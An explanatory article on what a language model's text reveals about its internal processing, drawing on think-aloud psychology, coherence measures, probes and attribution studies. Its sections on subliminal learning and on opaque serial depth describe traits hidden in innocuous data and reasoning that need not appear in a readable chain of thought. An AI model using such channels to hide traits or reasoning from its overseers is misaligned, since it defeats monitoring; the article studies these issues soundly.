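# What the wording of a language model's text reveals about its internal processing

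## Text features, internal processing and the human precedent

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many models now write out their reasoning before an answer, explain the answer afterwards, and reply to questions about what they are "thinking". Users, developers and safety researchers read this text for clues about the model's internal processing. A sentence that opens with "wait, that's wrong" seems to show that the model caught an error, and a page that jumps between subjects seems to show that its processing was muddled.

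To check an inference from a model's wording to its internal processing, a researcher has to compare a text feature with an internal variable. Anyone can compute or annotate a text feature, such as the number of hedges, from the words alone. A researcher measures an internal variable inside the model while it runs. Psychologists faced a similar problem with human speech but couldn't observe the speaker's internal processing in any detail. Much of the current reasoning about models borrows from their work.

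### How a language model produces text

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, one component (attention) brings in information from earlier tokens, and another transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and call the numbers at any stage activations, or hidden states.

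After the last layer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It converts the scores into a probability distribution:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the temperature T sets how evenly the probability spreads across the tokens. A sampling procedure draws one token, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

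Much of a language model's computation does not appear in its text. If "so" had a probability of 0.40 and "wait" had 0.35, the reader sees only the token that was sampled. That token then becomes input, so a chance draw can change everything after it. Later steps can also use the activations of earlier tokens, so information can pass forward without appearing in any word.

Three kinds of text relate differently to this process. The chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. The model takes these tokens as input when it generates the answer, so they can contribute to the computation that produces it. An explanation written after the answer cannot have helped produce it. A self-report, such as "I am unsure about this", describes the model's own state and can appear anywhere, including inside the other two.

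### What "internal processing" can mean

If someone asks a model for the highest mountain in the country whose capital is Lima, a researcher can investigate three separate questions about how it answers. The first is whether the model's activations represent Peru at some point, although the word never appears. The second is at which layer or token the answer becomes readable from the activations. The third is whether the representation of Peru affects the answer, which the researcher can test by replacing the activity that stands for Peru with activity that stands for Kenya and seeing whether the answer changes to Mount Kenya. Evidence on one question does not settle the others, since a model can represent Peru without using that representation to find the mountain.

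Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define the causal meaning exactly. A network implements an algorithm if the network's states and interventions can be translated into the algorithm's so that intervening on the network and then translating the result always matches making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Their toy algorithm takes four binary inputs, checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and then checks whether those two results agree. In the small network that implements it, the variable "the first two match" corresponds to two units having equal values, and no single unit represents it. A researcher can test this by running the network on a different input, copying the values of those two units into the original run, and checking whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.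 Neural network researchers often call this method activation patching.

Three other methods recur in the research on language models:

- A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from activations, for example whether the answer in progress is correct. A successful probe shows that the information is there to read. It leaves open whether the model uses it.
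- A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many thousands. People then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The label is an interpretation, and it can be wrong or too narrow.
- Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations during generation and watching what happens to the output. It gives causal evidence, though a large addition can push the model into states that it would never reach by itself.

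### The text features

The following invented passage contains all the features that matter here.

> (1) The reservoir loses about a tenth of its water each month. (2) It works like a savings account with a percentage fee, where the fee shrinks as the balance does. (3) So after two months about 80 percent remains. (4) Wait, the second tenth comes off 90, not 100, so it is 81 percent. (5) Proportional decline is a general property of such processes. (6) The dam was probably built in the 1960s. (7) I notice that I feel drawn to the rounder figure.

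| Text feature | Usual measurement | In the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Topic shift | A fall in similarity between adjacent segments | Sentence 6 leaves the arithmetic for the dam's history |
| Coherence | Average similarity of adjacent sentences, or a human rating | Strong from 1 to 4, weak at 6 |
| Abstraction level | Human concreteness ratings of the words | "Reservoir" and "water" in 1 are concrete; "property" and "processes" in 5 are abstract |
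| Cross-domain integration | Annotation of analogies and other links between subject areas | Sentence 2 connects water loss with banking |
| Hedges | Count of words on a fixed list | "Probably" in 6; on some lists also "about" in 1 and 3 |
| Self-correction | Markers such as "wait", ideally with a changed claim | Sentence 4 replaces 80 with 81 |
| Introspective vocabulary | Count of mental-state words about the writer | "I notice" and "I feel drawn" in 7 |

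Metacognitive wording, or words about the writer's own thinking, consists of hedges, self-corrections and introspective words. Sentence 4 is also an inflection point, a step at which the text backtracks or reconsiders. A program that only counts "wait" would give it the same score if the figure had stayed at 80, so the choice of measure partly determines what a study can find.

### Think-aloud reports as data

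In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) made the best-known case for using what people say as evidence of how they think. They treated a verbal report as one more piece of behaviour, like a response time or an eye movement, with no special authority. A psychologist who used a report needed a theory of how people produce it.

Ericsson and Simon's theory centres on short-term memory, which they suggest holds about four items at a time. A person who thinks aloud puts some of these items into words. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 might hold the carried 3, then the intermediate product 315, then the total 765, and could report any of these. Someone adding 3 and 4 retrieves 7 directly, so they have no intermediate step to report. As practice makes a skill automatic, its steps stop passing through short-term memory and no longer appear in the reports. Ericsson and Simon compared this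 to running a program in compiled instead of interpreted form.

The theory predicts that thinking aloud during a task should work best. A report given immediately afterwards can still draw on fresh memory, but a general question such as "How did you do these tasks?", asked after many trials, leads people to theorise rather than remember. A subject who mentions a subgoal unprompted also gives better evidence than one who answers "yes" to "Did you use X as a subgoal?", because answering "yes" requires no memory of the process.

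In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, which Ericsson and Simon cite as supporting evidence, subjects stated a rule on each trial and then placed a card. They put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This shows agreement between words and the next action on a simple task, so it is weaker evidence about long or difficult reasoning. Psychologists still build on the think-aloud method, as in *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) and *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026).

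### When people misreport causes

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), published three years before Ericsson and Simon's article, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, virtually everyone denied that it had influenced their choice.

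In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs and later named items in various categories. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across eight such cues, the rate of expected answers rose from 10 to 20 percent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never cited them as reasons for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box.

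Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer questions about what influenced their judgments from general theories about what plausibly causes what. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having participants read a job application in which five details varied, including the applicant's looks and whether she had spilled coffee. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed the effects from a one-line description of each detail. The two sets of answers correlated between .77 and .99.

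For ratings of intelligence, the participants' reports correlated .94 with the true effects, but the outsiders' guesses correlated .98. For the other three ratings, the participants' correlations ranged from −.31 to .14. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess would be. Almost the same criterion applies to language models.

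The evidence has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish. Critics later reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data and found signs that subjects had some access to their mental processes. Ericsson and Simon added that subjects could not have answered many of the questions from memory. A subject who saw only one version of an experiment never compared it with the other, and so cannot remember why the two groups differed. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed because psychologists cited it constantly but no experimental programme continued it.

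The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Both accept that people can report the intermediate results of their thinking, and both expect people's answers to be less reliable when they are asked about causes. By analogy, a chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, and an explanation given after the answer resembles a shopper's reply when asked why they chose a pair of stockings. How far the analogy holds is a separate question.

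### Coherence of speech as a clinical sign

Psychiatrists also infer mental processes from wording. They treat disorganised speech as a sign of formal thought disorder, a disturbance of thinking common in schizophrenia. In 2007 Elvevåg and colleagues proposed measuring this disorganisation automatically with latent semantic analysis, which gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. *Natural Language Processing markers in first episode psychosis* reports that they measured the similarity of adjacent words, the drift of an answer away from its topic, and the similarity between different people's speech. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The review *Linguistic findings in persons with schizophrenia* reports that this first attempt to distinguish patients from healthy speakers was 80 percent accurate.

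Bedi and colleagues (2015), in *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths*, tested a related measure on texts they had deliberately scrambled. More scrambling gave lower coherence scores. This shows that the measure responds to scrambling, but not necessarily to disturbed thought.

Later tests went less well. In *Automatic Detection of Incoherent Speech for Diagnosing Schizophrenia*, Iter, Yoon and Jurafsky (2018) applied the older measures to interviews with nine patients and five controls and found no significant difference. Long sentences raised the scores, and harmless fillers such as "um" lowered them. One rambling, repetitive passage about a stolen laptop scored 0.981. Versions that removed the fillers and used newer sentence vectors did separate the groups, but a sample of 14 people is weak evidence.

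Connecting words can also mislead. *Modeling Incoherent Discourse in Non-Affective Psychosis* distinguishes cohesion, the surface links between parts of a text, from coherence of meaning. It quotes a patient whose speech is full of "when", "then" and "therefore" but does not make sense.

The broadest test is *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* (He, Grodzki and colleagues, 2026), which compared 131 automatic measures with human ratings of coherence for texts in English, Chinese and Danish. Six measures correlated consistently with the ratings across the three languages, but nearly all the correlations were below 0.3 in size. The field's standard measure, average similarity between neighbouring words, was not one of the six. It even gives "fox tree jumped over the a" a higher score (0.194) than "A fox jumped over the tree" (0.160). The human raters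 agreed with each other only modestly, which limits how high any correlation could be.

In the same study, automatic scoring mostly failed, but human judgment did better. Raters who did not know the diagnoses found the speech of first-episode patients less coherent than that of healthy speakers, and patients with lower ratings tended to have stronger delusions. These results give some support to clinicians' inference from speech to illness. A study of language models can fail as the automatic scoring did if its score does not measure the property it is named after.

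### Which assumptions carry over

Ericsson and Simon could predict what people would leave out of their verbal reports because they had a theory of human memory. A language model doesn't have the human short-term store of about four items. Its bottleneck is the single token it outputs at each step, and we can't assume that the reasoning missing from its text is the practised or automatic part.

They also held that thinking aloud may slow a person down but doesn't change the course of their thought. This may not be true of a model, because every token it writes becomes input to the next step. A model's chain of thought may therefore be more closely tied to its answer than a person's speech is. It may also have no effect on the answer, if the activations determine the answer early.

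A person who says "wait, that's wrong" has usually noticed something. A model has learned from human writing in which those words precede corrections, and it can reproduce the pattern with or without a comparable internal event. It is also well placed to explain its own behaviour as Nisbett and Wilson's outsider would, because its training text is full of people explaining why people do things. Human norms for wording may not apply to models. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found model-written steps overly coherent, verbose and confident compared with those of real learners. A clinician can compare a patient with healthy speakers on the same task, but a similar baseline is harder to set for a model because its style changes with its training, prompt and sampling settings.

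In one respect, researchers who study models are far better off than psychologists who study people. Geiger and colleagues point out that these researchers can observe and alter the system almost without limit, constrained mainly by computing power. No psychologist in 1980 could copy the 315 from one subject's multiplication into another's and see whether the total changed. But researchers still have to work out which groups of units correspond to which steps, and in a large model that is most of the work.

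## Why the same text can come from different processes

Suppose a model writes "wait" in the middle of a calculation. Its activations may have registered an error (process A), or it may have reproduced a phrase that often appears at such points in its training text (process B). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how far the word should move a reader from one explanation towards the other:

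P(A | feature) / P(B | feature) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(feature | A) / P(feature | B)]

The left side is the posterior odds, or how much more probable A is than B once the reader has seen the feature. The prior odds, P(A) / P(B), are the same comparison before the reader has seen it. The remaining factor is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often each process produces the feature.

In an invented example, a reader puts the odds at 4 to 1 against a model having registered an error at a given step, then sees that it wrote "wait" there. If the model writes "wait" at 60 percent of the steps where it registered an error and at 15 percent of the others, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the odds become even. If training has taught the model to write "wait" at 60 percent of steps in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Even if a feature of the text sounds like thinking, it isn't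 evidence of which process produced the text when both processes produce it equally often.

The ratio can change with the model, the kind of task and the sampling settings. Nobody can estimate it from text alone, because an estimate requires cases in which the process is already known.

### Same text, different process

Two computer programs can add 48 and 27 by different methods. One adds column by column and carries the 1, and the other starts at 48 and counts up by one 27 times. Both print 75, and they give the same answer as each other for every other sum, so no number of printed answers would show which program produced them. A reader would have to time the programs or look at their code. Asking a language model to explain its answer may not reveal its method either, because it can describe the column method after using another one.

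*Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content* tested for the same situation in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. The experimenter prompted the model to reason in five ways, such as by analogy or by asking itself questions, but to write plain prose that looked the same each time. A classifier using measurements from inside the model recognised the self-questioning ("socratic") mode about 65 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which read only the text, recognised it 28 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. It mistook 12 of the 18 socratic texts for straightforward exposition.

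This evidence is weak because it comes from one person's work on one model with few samples. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 45 percent on the socratic texts, so those texts contained some signal that Opus missed. Word frequencies did almost as well as the internal measurements when averaged over all five modes (68 percent versus about 70 percent). They did far better on the contrastive mode, because words like "however" made that mode easy to identify.

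Conversely, the same model and prompt can produce texts with different features. Zanotto and Aroyehun (2025), in *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts*, measured the average similarity between sentences in texts from eleven models. GPT-2 scored 0.59 when it always took the most probable token and 0.29 when it drew tokens at random according to their probabilities. Always taking the most probable token but penalizing repeated words also gave 0.29. The 0.59 score probably reflects repetition, since only about a tenth of the words in those texts were distinct. For ChatGPT, the sampling method made almost no difference (0.38 against 0.37). A reader who doesn't know the sampling settings could therefore mistake an effect of the sampler for a sign of the model's internal state.

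### How much a token can carry

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, roughly the size Llama 3.1 uses, one token can carry at most log₂(128,000) ≈ 17 bits, and it carries that much only when all tokens are equally probable. A token the model gave a probability of 0.9 carries about 0.15 bits. An activation vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits to store, nearly 3,900 times the token's maximum, and a model computes at least one such vector per layer.

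The comparison shows why a token cannot fully record the state behind it, but the vector's storage size overstates how much information it contains. The vector depends only on the model's weights and the tokens so far. A ten-token prompt carries at most 170 bits, so a vector computed from it can hold at most 170 bits about the prompt. It would take nearly 3,900 randomly chosen tokens to fill the vector's storage.

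The amount of information that activations carry also depends on their precision. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, trained a network to reconstruct GPT-2's input from its activations. The network recovered 94 percent of the inputs exactly, but none after Bell added suitable noise to the activations. The noisy vectors took just as much space to store, but much of the information had been in differences too small to survive the noise.

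### Recomputing the activations

The activations depend only on the weights and the tokens so far, so anyone who has both can recompute them. Running the prompt and the finished text through the model once gives the activations at every position, apart from small rounding differences between machines. They don't need to repeat the random draws, because the text already contains their outcomes. They do need the whole prompt, including any hidden instructions, and the exact tokens, including any reasoning that the user never saw.

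When replay is possible, measuring the internal variable directly is much better than inferring it from a text feature. Text features are useful mainly when the weights or the prompt are missing. Users of the leading commercial models don't have the weights, and someone who finds a text online usually doesn't have the prompt. A developer who has both may still want a quick summary, such as a count of hedges, because it takes far less computation than running a large model again over millions of conversations.

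A mathematical result about activations can seem to promise more. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. "Injective" means exactly this, that no two inputs share an output. For two prompts s and s′, they consider the squared distance between the resulting activation vectors as a function of the model's weights θ:

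f(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The components of a typical model are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so f is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen weights have probability zero of landing in it. Weights that separate the two prompts are easy to construct, which rules out the first case. Models start training from random weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent does not push them into the thin set.

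They also compared the activations for 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt by trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed activations. It reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small's activations without error.

SIPIT needs the weights and the activations at every position, and a reader of the text has neither. The theorem also concerns the step from input to activations. The step from activations to a written token is many-to-one, since countless vectors can lead the model to write "yes". The theorem even gives a reason not to infer a model's process from its wording, because if a model answers "yes" to two different questions, the activations that produced the two answers almost surely differ.

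Even someone who has the activations may not be able to recover the input text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models are invertible only if the inputs are restricted to real text, because individual components discard information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that injectivity guarantees a single correct answer but doesn't provide an efficient way to compute it.

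### What the output probabilities reveal

Some companies let programmers see the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens, at least for the likeliest few. This is a much richer source than text. In the last step of a typical model, a fixed matrix W converts the final activation vector h into one score per token:

z = W h

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) shows that the scores always lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than h, and a similar restriction holds for the probabilities. If h has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, the 128,000 scores lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions. Someone with the full set of probabilities and the matrix W can generally solve for h, but a single sampled token narrows h down far less.

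The probabilities also identify the model. Most models rescale h just before this step, which places it on a sphere, and W then stretches the sphere into an ellipse. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows how that ellipse can serve as the model's signature.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a related structure over longer stretches of text. They built large tables of a model's scores, with a row for each prompt and columns for the tokens that might come after various continuations. The tables were approximately low-rank, meaning that adding a few patterns together in different proportions nearly reproduced every row. An untrained model did not show this structure clearly, so it seems to come from training.

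As a result, they could write the row for one prompt as a weighted sum of rows for unrelated or even nonsensical prompts. They then generated a reply to the first prompt while querying the model only on the nonsensical prompts. Over the first 15 tokens, this method's predictions were closer to the model's own than those of an earlier training checkpoint were (a total divergence of 4.95 against 6.55).

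Someone who has only a page of text can see none of this. In the earlier example of "so" and "wait", only a programmer with access to the probabilities would know that the choice was nearly a tie. Golowich and colleagues formalise the difference between having the probabilities and having only the text, for an idealised class of models with exact low-rank structure. They show that an efficient algorithm can learn any such model if it can request the probabilities, but argue that no efficient algorithm can learn every such model from sampled text alone, because that would require solving a problem that computer scientists believe to be hard.

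### What style reveals

Classifiers can identify the source of a text quite accurately. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one to identify which of five chat systems had written a text, and it was right 97.1 percent of the time. Word choice accounts for much of this accuracy. According to *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026), accuracy on the same task is still 88.9 percent when the words are shuffled, and 73.1 percent with formatting marks alone.

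Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) correctly identified which of eight model families had written a text 81 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 56 percent after they had another model paraphrase the texts and then removed formatting and punctuation, still well above the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. For pairs of models within the Llama family, accuracy was between 61 and 72 percent, where guessing would give 50.

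The strongest current models can recognize text from some developers' models without special training or a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked them to name the model behind stories, news articles and opinion pieces. The best three picked the right company for about 98 percent or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the eight other developers, no model exceeded 35 percent. The models almost never named the exact version. Claude Fable 5.2, the best of them, did so for one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

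All three mistakenly attributed at least 89 percent of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Anthropic has reported that Moonshot trained models on Claude's outputs, which may explain the mistakes. Style can pass from one model to another through training data, so it is partly a clue to which models' outputs a model was trained on. But *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that models trained on identical data can still differ detectably, and warns that attribution is sensitive to prompts and sampling settings.

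These results are mostly a reason for caution about inferring process from text. Both explanations of "wait" concern the same model, so a feature that only identifies the model has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them. A reader might also take some of these identifying features as signs of thought. Desai and colleagues found that the detectors associated hedged claims with GPT's news articles and opinion pieces, and one detector listed mid-sentence self-correction among the marks of Claude's stories. If models from two companies hedge at different rates, the gap may therefore reflect house style rather than a difference in processing.

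### Hidden traits in innocuous text

Text can also carry traces of a model's internal state that no human reader would notice. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they named subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. After removing everything except the numbers, they trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the lists. The student became more likely to answer "owl" when asked for its favourite animal.

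In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced the effect to a single direction in the activations. They computed a steering vector by averaging the difference between the teacher's activations with the animal instruction and with a neutral one. When they removed this vector while the teacher was writing its numbers, students trained on the numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they dropped the instruction and added the vector instead, students still acquired it. Training had shifted the students' activations in a direction closely aligned with the vector, and undoing the shift removed more than half of the effect.

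The trace in the text can be quite simple. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's lists with artificial ones that matched the originals only in how often each number appeared. The artificial lists kept between 40 and 92 percent of the effect in Pythia-160M, a very small model, but only 5 to 36 percent in the larger OLMo-1B. More of the signal in OLMo-1B must therefore lie in how the numbers depend on each other or on the prompt. Other work, summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), located the signal in the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens.

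The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depended on LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did obtain the effect while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, so LoRA is not always necessary. Nief, Fu and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the surrounding prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 13 percent without it. The untrained model's rate was 9 percent.

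Researchers similarly disagree about whether the teacher and student must be the same model. Blank and colleagues argue that the effect does not transfer between models, because different models represent concepts in different directions. Tang and colleagues found that it does transfer, but much more weakly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that it can also transfer when the teacher answers a broad range of questions instead of listing numbers.

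Subliminal learning is the best demonstration that ordinary-looking text can depend on an internal variable with no visible connection to its subject, but it offers little help in interpreting a single passage. Student models typically train on about 10,000 lists, and a very small likelihood ratio per list can compound into a large one over that many. If the lists were independent and each were only 1.001 times as probable from an owl-loving teacher as from a neutral one, the combined ratio for 10,000 lists would be about 22,000.

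### Does the reasoning pass through the text?

Researchers disagree about how much of a model's reasoning its chain of thought contains, so these problems may apply there too, even though the model uses the chain of thought to reach its answer.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that reasoning takes place mainly in latent states, meaning the sequence of activations, and that the written steps show only part of it. Wang compares this view with two others, that reasoning depends on the written steps themselves and that it depends on extra computation in whatever form. The extra-computation view is supported by the finding that, on some tasks, models keep much of the benefit of a chain of thought when meaningless filler replaces the words. Two findings support the latent-state view. Probes can detect whether an answer will be correct before the text reaches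 it, as happens in performative reasoning, and steering a few internal features can improve accuracy without any written steps.

Wang admits that most of these studies change the text, the activations and the amount of computation together, and proposes latent reasoning only as a default assumption. It would lose that status if experiments that kept the amount of computation equal repeatedly showed that editing the written steps changes answers more than editing the activations does. Wang also accepts that written steps can be essential when a system forces the answer to depend on them, for example by passing them to a separate program that computes the result.

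However, in a standard model, a computation that needs more sequential steps than the layers allow must pass through written tokens. Information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, even when attention carries it to later tokens. After the last layer, it can only affect the choice of a token, and only that token is fed back into the first layer.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations between one readable point and the next, in the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Operations that can run side by side count once, so adding up n numbers in pairs has depth log₂ n. For a model with L layers, activation vectors of D numbers and a text of T tokens, the depth grows as

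O(L (log T + log D))

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T steps for Google's Gemma 3 27B, where T is the length of the text. The bound is 11,662 steps for the longest text the model accepts, and doubling the length adds only 20. If certain widely believed but unproved conjectures are true, some problems that computers can solve efficiently, including certain planning problems, need more depth than circuits whose depth grows this slowly can provide.

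Thousands of operations still allow a model to do a lot of reasoning without writing it down, though models may not use all of that capacity. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on a birth year that they could find only through another person, without letting them write that intermediate step. Models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50 percent. Putting 500 tokens of background text before the question removed most of their advantage over guessing. When the question needed only one step, every model scored at least 99 percent. Today's leading models are far stronger, so the result probably understates how much they can do without writing out the steps.

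The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The serial argument applies to problems too deep for a single pass through the layers, and most of Wang's evidence concerns tasks that may not exceed that limit. The serial argument also explains the filler result. Filler is the same whatever the model has worked out, so it cannot carry an intermediate result back to the lower layers, and it should help only where the available depth was already sufficient. The written steps are therefore more likely to be part of the process when the problem is hard for the model, and most likely to play no part when the question is easy and the chain of thought is long.

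Even when a model's computation passes through its tokens, the tokens may not mean what they appear to mean. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count a token as readable if the model first learned it from human-produced material and has not since undergone changes that would turn it into a different kind of data. They acknowledge that the token still counts if later training makes the chain of thought illegible in practice. Their measure therefore limits how much computation can happen between tokens, but does not show whether a human could follow them.

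The limit also depends on the model's design. DiffusionGemma revises a whole block of text over many rounds instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's opaque serial depth at 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if DiffusionGemma's intermediate states are unreadable, and at 1.1 times if they are readable. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly in open models over recent years, but designs that feed activations directly back into the model could raise it substantially. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth.

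## Topic shifts and coherence

A program that looks for changes of subject cuts the text into segments, such as sentences or paragraphs, and turns each segment into a vector. It then compares each vector u with the next one, v, by their cosine similarity:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The program marks a topic shift where the similarity dips well below its surroundings.

Suppose a text has four paragraphs, and the program counts only the words "water", "year" and "king" in each:

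| Paragraph | Counts (water, year, king) | Similarity to the next paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 |
| 2 | (3, 2, 0) | 0.13 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 4) | 0.94 |
| 4 | (0, 2, 3) | |

For paragraphs 2 and 3, the numerator is 3×0 + 2×1 + 0×4 = 2 and the denominator is √13 × √17 ≈ 14.9, which gives 0.13. One way to score the dip is to add how far it lies below the value on each side, here about 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The program marks a shift if the score exceeds a threshold the researcher has chosen.

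Current programs usually get their vectors from an embedding model, a neural network that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. A paragraph about a lake and one about a reservoir therefore get similar vectors even if they share few words. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) note in *Parascopes* that these models tend to give too much weight to the first few tokens, so an opening phrase can change the score. The number of shifts a program finds also depends on segment length and the threshold.

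A dip could coincide with several different events inside the model. The activations might start to represent the new subject only at that point, or they might have represented it for some time already. They might also continue to represent the old subject long after the text has left it.

### Reading topics from activations

Some early evidence that activations represent topics relied on topic models, an older statistical method. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, for example 70 percent geology and 30 percent history. Each topic assigns a probability to every word, and a geology topic assigns high probabilities to words like "mineral" and "sedimentary". The best-known version, latent Dirichlet allocation, infers both the topics and the mixtures from word counts and ignores word order.

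In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) argued that predicting the next word should lead a language model to infer the mixture as well. If the order of the words made no difference to their probability, a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti would apply, and the probability of the next word would be

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(xₙ₊₁ | θ) p(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) dθ

Here θ is the document's topic mixture. The formula weights the prediction under each possible mixture by how probable that mixture is given the words so far, then adds up the results. A model that predicts well therefore behaves as if it had estimated θ. Word order matters in real text, so the theorem gives a reason to expect topic information in the activations but doesn't prove that it is there. However, a document's topics depend on word order much less than its grammar does.

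To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues fitted 20 topics to a large collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained a linear probe to predict each article's mixture of topics from a language model's activations. The probe identified the main topic 86.7 percent of the time with the smallest version of GPT-2 and 88.5 percent with the best model, compared with 5 percent for guessing. But when they gave the small GPT-2 random weights, the probe still scored 58.1 percent.

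A network with random weights has learned nothing about topics, but its activations are a scrambled function of the words, and a probe can unscramble them enough to find the topic. Only the gap of about 29 points between the trained and untrained networks reflects what GPT-2 learned. The gap was similar for informal newsgroup posts, with 61.4 percent for the trained network and 27.3 percent for the untrained one.

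Comparing the topic of a text with the topic a probe finds in the model's activations is partly circular. The model computes its activations from the text, so a probe may be able to recover from them almost anything a program could compute from the text itself. Some agreement is therefore guaranteed, and it isn't evidence that the wording reveals anything further about the process. More useful evidence comes from cases where the two topics could differ, such as when a probe looks for the topic of text the model has not yet written or for a subject the text has already left.

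### When the model prepares a shift

Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode a model's next paragraph from its activations at the paragraph break, before the model had written any of the paragraph. They used Llama 3.2 3B and two methods of decoding:

- They trained a linear map from the activations to the vectors used by SONAR, a separate network that can turn a vector back into text.
- They copied the activations at the break into a second run of the same model, whose prompt contained nothing but a paragraph break, and let it continue writing. This method needs no training.

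Another language model graded how well each decoded paragraph matched the real one. With the trained decoder, 76 percent of paragraphs were at least in a field related to that of the real paragraph, such as archaeology when the real one was about history. The figure was 43 percent for the copied activations and 4 percent for a model that started from a blank prompt. A model given the first ten tokens of the real paragraph reached 51 percent.

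The decoders recovered far less of the detail. Only 3 percent of the trained decoder's paragraphs, and 15 percent of those from copied activations, shared details and some supporting facts with the real paragraph. In one case the real paragraph was about understanding migraine triggers. The trained decoder produced repetitive advice about managing migraines, and the copied activations led to advice about sleep.

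The 76 percent looks more impressive than it is because the baseline is a blank prompt. Consecutive paragraphs usually share a subject, so a decoder that detected only the current subject would often match the next paragraph too. Pochinkov and colleagues did not test how well someone could guess the next paragraph from the preceding one alone.

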